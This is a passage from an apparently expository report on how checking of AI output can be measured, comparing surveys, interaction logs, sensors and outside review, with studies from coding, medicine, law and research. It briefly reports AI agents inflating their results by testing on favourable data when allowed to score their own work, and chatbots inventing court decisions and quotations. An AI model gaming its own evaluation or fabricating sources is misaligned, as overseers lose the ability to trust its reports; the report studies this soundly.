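Answers to questions about errors depend on wording as much as answers to questions about checking do. When Warren and colleagues asked how often people had received false or inaccurate answers from chatbots in the past 30 days, 81% said it had happened at least rarely. When Oyemike and colleagues asked what challenges or concerns people had with AI tools, about 9% ticked "gives wrong answers". The tools may have worked better for one group than the other, but someone who sees occasional errors and isn't concerned by them would report them in Warren's survey without ticking that box in Oyemike's.

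In the O'Reilly survey, 39% of workers said that they had acted on AI answers that turned out to be inaccurate or unsuitable. It is hard to infer the share of bad answers from this figure, because it also depends on how many answers each worker used. In a hypothetical case where each worker used 500 answers, and one in every 1,000 turned out to be wrong after the worker acted on it, about 39% of workers would have at least one such mistake to report. If each worker used only 50 answers, the error rate would have to be one in every 100 to produce the same result. The 39% may also include workers who acted on answers that were accurate but unsuitable.

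The words "turned out to be" matter too, because workers can say yes only if they discovered the mistake. In an invented example, workers at one firm each act on ten wrong answers a year, and each error has a 2% chance of being discovered. Workers at a second firm each act on only five, but colleagues review the work, and each error has a 20% chance of being discovered.

| | First firm | Second firm |
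|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers acted on, per worker | 10 | 5 |
| Chance that each comes to light | 2% | 20% |
| Workers who know of at least one | 18% | 67% |

The second firm has half as many errors and nearly four times as many workers who would report one. If O'Reilly persuaded more British workers to check answers, they would probably find more errors in work they had already handed over, so the 39% might rise at first even as their work improved. A company that buys training and then repeats the survey could easily conclude that the training had failed.

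In the survey by Oyemike and colleagues, 91.5% of people who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources cross-checked AI output, compared with 80.8% of everyone else. The researchers interpret checking as a response to unreliable answers, but checking could also lead people to discover more of them. The survey asked about both at the same time, so its data can't show which came first.

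Better questions would help somewhat. A survey could say, "Think of the last AI answer you used at work. What did you do before you used it?" This question is about one event instead of a habit, so the replies would give a rough share of answers checked rather than the share of people who ever check. METR recommends defining the quantity carefully and surveying managers or productivity researchers in preference to the people who do the work. That may be good advice for measuring productivity, but managers know only about the errors that reach them.

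### What people can report well

People are much better placed to report a check they chose to skip, because they know at the time that they are skipping it. One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed said she would click on a source, but probably not if she was in a rush, because it would mean extra work. Such admissions are also more believable than claims to have checked, since most people want to appear careful.

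Self-report can supply reasons, which nobody else can observe directly. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 59% of people said they double-checked AI answers to make sure their own information was accurate, 52% before passing information on, and 39% when the subject was important. One of Ryser's respondents gave a rule for when not to check: "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". If two people leave a source unopened, one may have decided the answer didn't matter and the other may never have thought of checking. An employer who wants more checking needs to know each person's reason, because the first may be right to save her time.

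The reasons people give for their decisions can be wrong. Mosier's pilots justified their decisions with signs they had never seen. People who say they check suspicious answers may be sincere and still fail to check the answers that are wrong, as happened in Yazan's experiment. An employer can use such explanations to decide what to test, then check them against people's behaviour.

Self-report is also good for learning about near misses, errors that someone catches before they do any harm. The person who catches the error is often the only witness. If the charity analyst had spotted the 8.4% and changed it to 4.8%, the finished brief would show no sign of the chatbot's mistake. Someone who compared the draft with the final version would see the change, but the analyst could explain that she had remembered the official number from a news report, so her employer would learn that she had caught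 the error by luck.

A collection of near misses shows the kinds of error a tool makes and how people catch them, but it over-represents errors that are easy to see. Of Ryser's respondents who had met hallucinations, 58% said they had recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content, a clue that a well-written falsehood would not give. Staff trained only on the near misses they reported would be practising on errors they already catch.

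People can also supply context that is missing from the measurements. In METR's second trial, developers submitted tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they had to do without AI. The recorded times covered only submitted tasks, so METR had to ask developers about the rest. Between 30% and 50% said they had held some tasks back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One explained that he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 by hand.

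METR infers that its trial missed the tasks on which AI helps most, and that the true speedup is therefore probably larger than its estimates. That inference relies on the developers' self-reports. They are a good source on which tasks they held back, since that was their own decision. They may be less reliable on whether a task would have taken 20 hours by hand, because the developers in METR's first trial got that kind of judgement wrong.

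## Interaction logs and instruments: what they record and what they miss

An interaction log doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. If the housing analyst said she had checked the rent figure, a log could show whether she had clicked on any source.

| What software or sensors record | What the record can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptances and rejections | Which outputs the person let through | Whether those outputs were right |
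| Edits | What she changed and when | Why she changed it, and whether she read the rest |
| Clicks on sources | Which pages she opened | Whether she read them, or looked somewhere else |
| Test runs | Which inputs she tried and what came out | Whether she understood the result |
| Time | How long she had the work open | Whether she was reading, waiting or making tea |
| Full session replay | The order of prompts, edits and tests | Her reasoning, and anything she did in another program |
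| Gaze | Where her eyes pointed | Whether she took in what was there |
| Heart rate | Changes in arousal or effort | What caused them |

None of these records shows whether the output was right. Suppose the worker with the thousand drafts edits a draft only when she catches an error. Her log then contains 40 edited drafts and 960 unedited ones. Sixty of the unedited drafts are wrong, and nothing in the log distinguishes them from the 900 that needed no editing.

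### Rising approval of AI-written code

Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a pull request, which someone else reviews before it becomes part of the project. The website GitHub keeps a public record of these reviews for many projects, so researchers can follow the same reviewers over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents. The reviewers approved 30.1% in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Their average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest.

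Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were probably falling into a habit of approving. But the agents' makers updated them during those months, and if the agents started writing better code, that could also explain why approvals rose and comments fell. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

Yu and colleagues looked for indirect evidence instead. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards everyone. But we'd expect the same pattern if the agents improved and the human contributors didn't. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which Yu and colleagues interpret as a sign of less inspection. This is a weak sign, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on.

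The log's measure of time is also hard to interpret. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think this more likely reflects longer waits in a queue than more careful reviewing. GitHub records when a request was opened and when the review arrived, but not how long anyone spent reading.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for habituation in the wording of reviews from the same collection of pull requests. Four simple text measures stayed flat. A more elaborate measure, which uses a language model to turn sentences into numbers, showed that individual reviewers' style drifted, but style can drift without reviewers becoming careless.

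The measured difference in review rates between AI-written and other code depends on how researchers count. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research software from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author, and the rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Some AI use also leaves no trace, so some of the code counted as "non-AI" may have come from a tool.

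### The same sessions by self-report, log and sensor

To find out which records distinguish caught errors from missed ones, researchers need to know where the errors are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, it made an error that failed an automatic check, with a comment exposing the problem. In the remaining two, it produced a "silent defect", an error that the check didn't detect.

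Participants had to pass the check before handing over their work, but the instructions warned that it covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. The researchers logged all these actions, tracked gaze with smart glasses and recorded heart and breathing measurements with a watch. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met the requirements and how thoroughly they had checked it.

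The researchers had usable outcomes for 71 silent-defect tasks. Participants resolved the defect in 28 of them (39%).

| Average on silent-defect tasks | Defect resolved | Defect not resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, first three tasks | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence, last three tasks | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Self-rated thoroughness | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Time on task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
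| Eye fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |

Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), so the ratings were nearly useless as a warning. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, but there was no evidence that this made their confidence better calibrated.

Thoroughness ratings were more informative, provided the researchers compared each person's rating with that person's usual one. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they resolved the defect. Comparing ratings between people was much less useful, since someone who generally gave high ratings didn't necessarily check more than someone who gave low ones. An employer using these ratings would therefore need several from each worker. Participants gave the ratings after the task, so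 finding a defect may itself have made them feel thorough.

Time on task has a similar problem. A person who finds a defect still has to fix it and test the fix, so some of the extra five minutes probably came after the discovery. Time without typing may include waiting for the agent to make the fix, as well as reading and thinking. Before a person accepts the code, neither measure necessarily shows that she is about to miss a defect.

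Time spent is also misleading when tasks differ. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on a task about merging overlapping class times, and only 1 of 12 resolved the defect. They spent an average of 6.1 minutes on a billing task, and 9 of 12 resolved the defect. An employer who rechecked the fastest work first would have started with the billing task, where most participants had resolved the defect.

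Across all participants, people made fewer eye fixations per minute when they resolved a defect than when they missed one. But the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed another made about 7 more fixations per minute on the task where they succeeded, so the overall difference seems to have come from differences between people. After adjustment for time and other factors, gaze did not reliably indicate whether a person had resolved the defect.

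Heart and breathing measurements from the watch didn't reliably distinguish resolved from unresolved defects, or faulty code from correct code. They mostly showed arousal declining over the session, perhaps as participants got used to the laboratory. A pulse sensor in the glasses gave data too noisy to use. Averaging the measurements over a whole task could also have hidden a brief reaction to something suspicious.

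Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the resolution rate.

### Where the checking went wrong

The billing task shows why the number of checks is a poor measure of their quality. The code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total, but it ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

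Dissanayake and colleagues used the logs, with video where an action was unclear, to trace how far each participant got.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required automatic check alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
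| Recognised the defect but didn't resolve it | 4 |
| Resolved it after a relevant test or other targeted check | 26 |
| Resolved it by inspecting and editing the code | 2 |

Participants did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks (92%), so a manager who counted checks would have thought them careful. Most of the misses happened because people checked the wrong thing. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, the participant never produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In five, the participant had the evidence but didn't see what it meant. In the other four, the participant recognised the problem but didn't fix it. Overall, participants recognised the defect in about 45% of tasks (32 of 71) and resolved it in 39%.

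Participants improved without checking more often. They made extra checks in 92% of silent-defect tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, while the share of defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks produced revealing evidence, and they recognised it more often. Counting the checks in a log would not have shown this improvement.

The researchers had to know where the defect was to decide which checks were relevant. An employer usually doesn't know that, but could compare the tests in a log with the list of requirements to find any that nobody had tested. One participant did something similar during the experiment. The supplied example never tested whether the code treated capital and small letters alike, so the participant tested this, and the code failed.

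It is unclear whether a visible error makes people more alert to a silent one. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more alert but the effect faded quickly. However, participants who had not yet had a visible failure in that round resolved 39%, so fading alone should have returned the rate to about that level. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from only six people.

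The study's other results also need some caution. The tasks were short, the researchers chose the defects, and the share resolved ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. After seeing the first round's results, one participant suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully, which people may not do at work. One researcher classified all the messages and test code. A second independently classified about a quarter of them and agreed with the first 75% of the time.

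### Logs beside surveys

Clicks on references can help researchers compare what people say about checking with what they do. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The researchers didn't mention the references, so participants could decide for themselves whether to open them. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

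Most people in the surveys by Warren and Oyemike said they verified AI answers. Ouyang and Narechania's results don't show that these respondents were lying, because they measured how often people interacted with references, not what share of people ever did. Someone who opens one reference in ten can truthfully say that she verifies answers sometimes, so the comparison suggests that a high percentage in a survey is compatible with people leaving most references unopened. The samples were also very different, and the cursor data miss anyone who read a source's name without pointing at it or already knew the answer.

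In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from 800 devices, collected by JetBrains, which makes programming software, between October 2022 and October 2024. Half the devices belonged to people who had used the company's AI assistant every month from April 2024, and half to people who had never used it. The researchers also surveyed 62 developers who used AI tools.

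| Survey: effect of using AI | Logs: what the software counted | Monthly trend, AI users | Monthly trend, non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% said productivity rose | Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| 48% said code quality rose | Debugging sessions started | No clear trend | −0.46 |
| 44% said they edited more, 50% saw no change | Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| 37% said they used more outside code, 44% saw no change | Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
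| 26% said they switched tasks more, 53% saw no change | Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

Sergeyuk and colleagues caution against treating the survey and the logs as interchangeable measures. A developer asked about productivity might think of finished features, whereas the logs count characters. A developer who returns to the editor after looking up a function has switched windows but may not feel that she has switched tasks.

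The researchers nevertheless conclude that AI often changes work in ways that developers don't notice. Their data can't establish this, because they didn't compare the survey answers with logs from the same 62 people. Those developers may have described their own work accurately. To test whether people notice the changes, researchers would need to log people's sessions and ask those same people about the same actions over the same period.

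Neither source shows whether the code was correct. Starting fewer debugging sessions could mean a developer had fewer bugs or had stopped looking for them. More deletions could mean she was removing the AI's mistakes, changing her mind or writing more. The comparison between the groups is also uncertain, because people chose whether to use the assistant, and a "non-user" might have had ChatGPT open in a browser.

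### Reconstructing a session

A log of separate events often can't show which prompt led to which code change. *RECAP* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tries to connect them for programmers who use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The tool stores the conversation with Copilot and copies the code whenever it changes, even if the programmer never saves the change. It then compares the code Copilot proposed with the edits made over the next five minutes. A researcher can replay the session and see which edits probably came from the AI.

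He and colleagues tried the tool with 41 students on a two-week project and collected 2,034 prompts and 8,239 edits. The replays showed events that could not be seen in the final code. One student pasted the same error message into the chat three times in 11 minutes. The AI confidently offered a different fix each time, and each one led back to the original error.

The recordings still had gaps. Only 29 of the 41 students had any chat data, because others used AI tools outside the editor. The tool marks a large or very fast insertion as probably coming from elsewhere, but it can also mark a long passage that a student typed by hand. The share of edits the tool attributed to AI fell over the project. Students may have relied on AI less, but some of the decline could have come from students switching from Copilot to ChatGPT in a browser.

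*CodeWatcher* (Basha, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler tool that records eight kinds of event, including insertions, deletions, pastes and switches to another program. In controlled trials it recorded nearly all of them correctly. It was much harder to work out afterwards which lines of the finished code had come from AI. A program that compared the finished code with the logged insertions had a precision of 77% and a recall of 41.5%, meaning that roughly three-quarters of the code it labelled as AI-generated was, but it missed more than half of the AI-generated code. The test involved only three developers, so these figures could easily change. Still, an employer who used a program like this to count the AI's errors might attribute many of them to the staff.

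Researchers can also watch recordings and classify what people do. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (*Sharp Tools*, 2025) recorded 19 Microsoft developers working with an AI agent on 33 real problems in software they knew. They divided the sessions into actions such as writing a prompt, reading an explanation or checking a code change. To test the categories, a second researcher classified one session without seeing the first's labels. Their agreement was 0.92 for the developers' actions and 0.89 for the conversations with the agent, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

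The developers watched the agent work during 95% of the responses that changed code, examined the changes after 67%, and read the agent's explanation after 31%. These figures measure how often the developers looked, but not how many errors they caught. Excluding problems that developers abandoned for outside reasons, Kumar and colleagues counted 16 of the remaining 29 as successes because the developers were satisfied with the result. Although the recordings were detailed, this measure of success was still a form of self-report, and a developer who had overlooked a serious mistake could have been satisfied.

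### What recording costs

The more completely a tool records a session, the more it reveals about the person. RECAP keeps text that a student typed and then deleted without saving. It replaces user identifiers with codes before uploading the data, but the prompts and programs could still contain names or other private details. The students knew about the data collection from the start of the course and could choose whether to take part in the research. A worker whose employer records her sessions may find it harder to refuse.

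Privacy can also conflict with the need to check what happened. Sergeyuk and colleagues can't release the raw logs of the 152 million events they analysed because of confidentiality agreements with JetBrains, so other researchers have no public copy to check. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, propose audit logs that nobody can alter and that link each AI judgement to the person who approved it. They note that data protection law gives people rights to have data erased, but leave open how a review system should handle this. A permanent record of a named reviewer makes those rights harder to satisfy.

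People may also behave differently when they know someone is watching. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this could apply to their developers, who worked by remotely controlling a researcher's computer. The developers also had to think aloud, which could slow them down, so the researchers didn't analyse how long each activity took. Observation may make people more careful, but laboratory work can make them less careful. One of Dissanayake's participants said the tasks felt low-stakes, so they didn't seem to need as much effort.

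A measure can also stop being useful once people have a reason to improve their scores. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that targets for lines of code, review speed or the number of pull requests can encourage the wrong behaviour, and that AI makes such figures trivial to manipulate. Measures of checking could be manipulated too. Reviewers who were required to open every source could close each one without reading it, and those given a minimum review time could leave the draft open while they did something else. Dissanayake's programmers spent longer on the tasks where they resolved defects, but they had no reason to prolong their work. If their pay had depended on time spent, that link might well have disappeared.

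### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on both logs and automation bias for systems it classes as high-risk, such as many used in recruitment or medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system works. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

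These rules mainly concern the system's operation. They don't generally require a record of whether a reviewer opened a source, how long she looked at an output or why she accepted it. For most remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match a face on camera to a database, the Act does require logs to identify the people who verified the results.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and awareness alone may not raise that share much, since even the trained physicians in Qazi's trial did worse when the advice contained planted errors.

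The EU postponed these requirements in 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July. They moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot that helps a charity draft a brief on rents would normally fall outside these rules, so they wouldn't require anyone to log the analyst's session.

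## External review: who else finds the error, and what reviewers miss

Even with a complete log of the housing analyst's session, someone would have to discover that 8.4% was wrong. If the analyst doesn't, an outside reviewer might, by checking the finished brief, going through the recorded session or redoing the work without the chatbot.

### What each kind of review can find

A reviewer who compares the brief with the statistics office's table will find the wrong figure, regardless of what the analyst remembers. But she can't tell from the brief whether the chatbot or the analyst introduced the mistake, or how many other mistakes the analyst had already corrected.

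A recording of the session could answer both questions. It can also expose bad work behind a result that looks sound. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites several examples from AI systems that do research. Luo and colleagues found that failures in such systems were often hard to detect from the final manuscript but much easier to detect from the full record and code. Zhong and colleagues found that AI agents inflated their results when they could score their own work, for example by testing a model on a favourable part of the data, and someone who read only the final score would have no reason to doubt it.

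Repeating the work without the tool is the best way to find omissions. Suppose the chatbot's brief leaves out a recent change in the law on rent increases. A reviewer who checks it sentence by sentence may find every sentence true. A second analyst who writes her own brief from official sources will probably mention the new law, and comparing the two briefs will show the gap. Repeating the work costs as much as doing the job without AI, so most employers could afford it only for a sample. The second analyst also makes mistakes, and two good briefs can cover different things, so someone has to check each difference against the facts.

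### Keeping the reviewer from making the same mistake

A reviewer who sees the tool's answer may be drawn to the same mistake, as participants in Shi and colleagues' study seem to have been when they saw Sonnet's suggestions.

Blinding means withholding information that could sway the reviewer, such as the tool's answer, the author's name or whether the author used AI. Hiding the author's name protects against favouritism, but it won't stop a reviewer from believing a fluent false sentence. The reviewer has to see the draft to check it, but a manager could have her look up a figure it contains, such as last year's rent rise, before she opens it.

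A reviewer also needs to be independent, meaning that her mistakes don't tend to coincide with those of the person or tool she is checking. Blinding helps but can't guarantee independence. The *EduPanel* experts hadn't yet seen the AI's scores when they all missed the mistake about cell division. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors (an invented figure), 4% get past both when their misses are unrelated, and 20% do when they miss the same ones.

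Errors can survive when the check on them isn't independent. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. According to Charlotin's database of such incidents, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers stood by the decisions when the opposing side and the court challenged them. They also submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had generated too.

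*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a similar mistake by a Louisiana lawyer in 2026. A law clerk caught fabricated quotations in his first draft, which the chatbot Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the result without reviewing it or having anyone independent check it. The judge found seven more quotations that earlier rulings either did not contain or did not support.

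### Three comparisons from medicine

Flynn and colleagues (2002) compared three ways of finding medication errors in 36 American hospitals and nursing facilities. Observers watched staff give medicines and compared each dose with the prescriber's order. Reviewers also looked for errors in the patients' charts and in incident reports. All three methods covered the same 2,556 doses, and a research pharmacist confirmed 457 errors among them.

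Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, looked instead for adverse events, meaning physical injuries that medical care had caused or contributed to. Their random sample included 795 adult patients from three large US hospitals. In the structured record review, trained reviewers searched each chart for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result or an order for an antidote, and investigated any they found. A physician then had to confirm each event. The researchers compared this method with automated indicators based on billing and discharge codes, and with the hospitals' voluntary reports.

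Jha and colleagues (1998) had earlier compared chart review, automated surveillance and voluntary reports of injuries caused by drugs.

| Share found by each method | Flynn: 457 medication errors | Classen: 393 adverse events | Jha: 617 drug injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | 66% (300) | Not used | Not used |
| Review of patients' records | 4% (17) | 90% (354) | 65% |
| Automated screening | Not used | 9% (35) | 45% |
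| Voluntary or incident reports | 0.2% (1) | 1% (4) | 4% |

Voluntary reports did badly everywhere, including in a psychiatric hospital where staff had reported nine medication errors and a team reviewing 31 patients' records found 2,194 (*Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors*). One reason is that staff have to know they made an error before they can report it, as the review *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* points out. An observer only has to see that the dose differs from the order.

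Record review found 4% of the errors in one study and 90% of the events in another, mainly because the researchers were looking for different things. A nurse who gives the wrong dose will usually write down the dose she meant to give, so the chart looks correct. An injury is more likely to leave traces in the chart, such as a new prescription or a longer stay.

The two totals were also reached differently. Flynn's 457 came from a pharmacist's judgement, whereas Classen's 393 includes only injuries that at least one of the three methods found, so the 90% overstates how complete the record review was. At one hospital, a separate physician-led team examined everything on file about the patients. Of the patients that team found to have had at least one adverse event, the structured review identified 94.9%, the automated indicators 5.8% and the voluntary reports none. This is better evidence,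 though the team could still find only what someone had documented. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed the structured review and paid for part of the study, and all the researchers had ties to the institute. That is a reason for some caution about the structured review's excellent results, but much less about the failure of voluntary reports, which other researchers have found repeatedly.

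In Jha's comparison, only 12% of the injuries were found by both the chart reviewers and the computer. A hospital that replaced its chart reviewers with the computer would therefore have missed a different set of injuries.

Voluntary reports should have the same weakness in AI-assisted work, and triggers may be useful there too. An employer could look for corrections sent to clients, or for figures in a report that don't appear on any page its author opened, and have someone review those cases in full. The employer would first have to test these triggers on known errors, since they may not work as well as an order for an antidote.

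The hospital percentages themselves don't carry over to office work. A wrong rent figure doesn't cause symptoms, as a wrong dose can, so it may leave no trace for a later reviewer to follow. Hospital observers could also compare each dose with a written order, but no order specifies what a good policy brief should contain. Software can record office work more cheaply than an observer can follow a nurse, but Flynn's observers also knew what the right dose was, and a recording alone doesn't provide that kind of standard.

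### Errors that outsiders found

Court filings are the largest public collection of AI mistakes that their writers failed to catch. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a vendor that analysed it. Most cases involve people who represented themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

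Charlotin records who used AI, which tool, what it invented and how the court responded. He has no separate column for who found the error, so there is no simple tally. The opposing lawyers and the court raised the problem in *Mata*, and the judge found it in the Louisiana case. The lawyers and judges had good reason to look, because an opponent gains by showing that a precedent doesn't exist, and a judge who relies on an invented one may issue a bad ruling.

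The Deloitte report had no opposing party to check it. The Australian government had paid for it and published it before Chris Rudge noticed anything wrong. One clue was a book attributed to a law professor at his university. Rudge had never heard of the book, and its title didn't fit her field. Most readers would have passed over the reference, as the people who prepared and accepted the report apparently did. Deloitte later issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a language model.

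Neither example gives an error rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many filings or reports people wrote with AI and how many of those contained errors, including unnoticed ones. The 2,184 cases would imply about 4,400 filings with invented material if courts noticed half of them, and about 218,000 if they noticed 1%. Both detection rates are hypothetical, and the database doesn't show which is more likely.

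Growth in the count is equally hard to interpret. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026, so it grew by half in less than five months. People may have filed more false citations, but judges may also have become more suspicious, and more people may have sent cases to Charlotin. The Straits Times notes that he relies on contributors and that his list can't be definitive. It gives 59 British cases out of about 1,600 in all. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had reached 100 by late October, but it includes suspected as well as confirmed cases.

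Outsiders also find some kinds of error more easily than others. Hicks points out that AI's legal mistakes include arguments that subtly hurt the client. An opposing lawyer will expose an invented precedent but has no reason to tell the court that the other side argued badly. Such arguments could be more common than false citations and still rarely appear in a database of court decisions.

Researchers can measure an error rate if they choose the outputs before they know which are wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Magesh and colleagues did this with legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering, and found that the tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers to test questions. The rate in court filings also depends on how many of those errors lawyers catch before filing.

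### What routine reviewers let through

The same approach can measure what reviewers miss in ordinary work. Researchers watched a hospital pharmacy fill 140,755 doses over seven months and found errors in 5,075 of them, or 3.6%. The pharmacists' routine checks caught 4,016 of those errors, or 79%, according to *Hospital pharmacy medication dispensing is highly accurate, but still inadequate*. That is much higher than the 44% caught by the *EduPanel* experts, perhaps because a pharmacist can compare the medicine with an order. The other 1,059 errors got through, so 0.75% of all doses were still wrong after review.

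Reviewers of online research seem to stop far less. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examined work on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used the chatbot at least weekly with 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had supplied or materially contributed to an answer in 7,100 of these, or 1%.

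The researchers who ran the studies approved 99.6% of the submissions that involved AI and 99.7% of the others. In 60 cases, the chat history showed that the instructions had prohibited AI and there was a decision about payment. All 60 workers' submissions were approved. If researchers really rejected 5% of such submissions, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing 60 approvals in a row, so the true rejection rate is probably lower than that. (This assumes that the 60 decisions were unrelated.)

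The figures show that an approval is almost no evidence of whether a person or a chatbot produced the answer. This is partly because about half of the submissions involved ratings, choices or exact answers, which have no writing style to arouse suspicion. Prolific's optional AI detector covers only open-ended questions. The figures don't show that reviewers missed 7,100 errors, because many studies may have allowed AI and an answer from ChatGPT isn't necessarily wrong. Approval also means only that the worker got paid. A researcher might suspect an answer, pay for it to avoid a dispute and leave it out of the analysis.

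The chat histories also showed more AI use than a survey did. Among the 408 workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one study. When Sehgal and colleagues asked a broader sample directly, 11% said they had used AI on a study, and a method that concealed individual answers gave 14%. About 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly, so if 68% of those had used it on a study, the true figure would be at least 43%. The comparison is rough because the 408 workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each and may have had more opportunities to use AI than the people surveyed.

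### A scientist and a team of AI agents

People and AI agents working together can also review one another as they go. Luthra and colleagues studied this at a synchrotron, a facility for producing intense X-rays. One scientist directed a team of agents built on Anthropic's Claude Code. The lead agent divided the work, while others ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. The team mapped films of nanoparticles in three sessions totalling more than 50 hours of activity.

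The researchers kept every message and used an AI model to trace who had introduced, caught and fixed each error. One participant did all three in only 7–13% of corrections. Two or more participants were involved in 59–68% of corrections.

The low figure doesn't mean that participants rarely noticed their own mistakes. The lead agent caught its own errors in 16–29% of all corrections, but many corrections needed only a clarification, not a fix, and sometimes another participant made the fix. Most participants were also AI agents, so "two or more participants" may not include a person. The scientist caught someone else's error in 18%, 8% and 18% of corrections in the three sessions, compared with 18%, 25% and 22% for the lead agent.

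The scientist and the agents tended to find different problems. In the third session, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent confirmed that the setting was correct, but the scientist noticed on a map of the results that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. Another agent then found and corrected the fault in the code. Checking the setting again would not have revealed this fault. The agents also caught mistakes by the scientist, who had given the wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten.

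The audit covers only errors that somebody caught, so it can't show what share the team missed. It also describes one scientist at one instrument. Still, if an employer asked each participant in such a team to report only the errors they had introduced and fixed themselves, the reports would leave out most of the corrections.

### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer can check every reference in every document, which few supervisors have time to do. The best system in Litvak's test found most of the planted errors. But an AI reviewer often works from another tool's output, and it can accept that tool's mistakes as a person might.

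In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested this on language models that look for security flaws in code. They gave the models functions written in C or C++, some with a flaw and some after a programmer had fixed it. Each function came with notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true, and others were false reassurances that a missing safety check was there or false warnings that an existing check was missing. The models could check the notes against the code.

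The results for one model, deepseek-chat, show how much the direction of the false note mattered:

| What the false note claimed | Correct verdicts with true notes | Correct verdicts with the false note |
|---|---|---|
| The flawed function has the safety check | 75% | 64% |
| The repaired function lacks the safety check | 67% | 79% |

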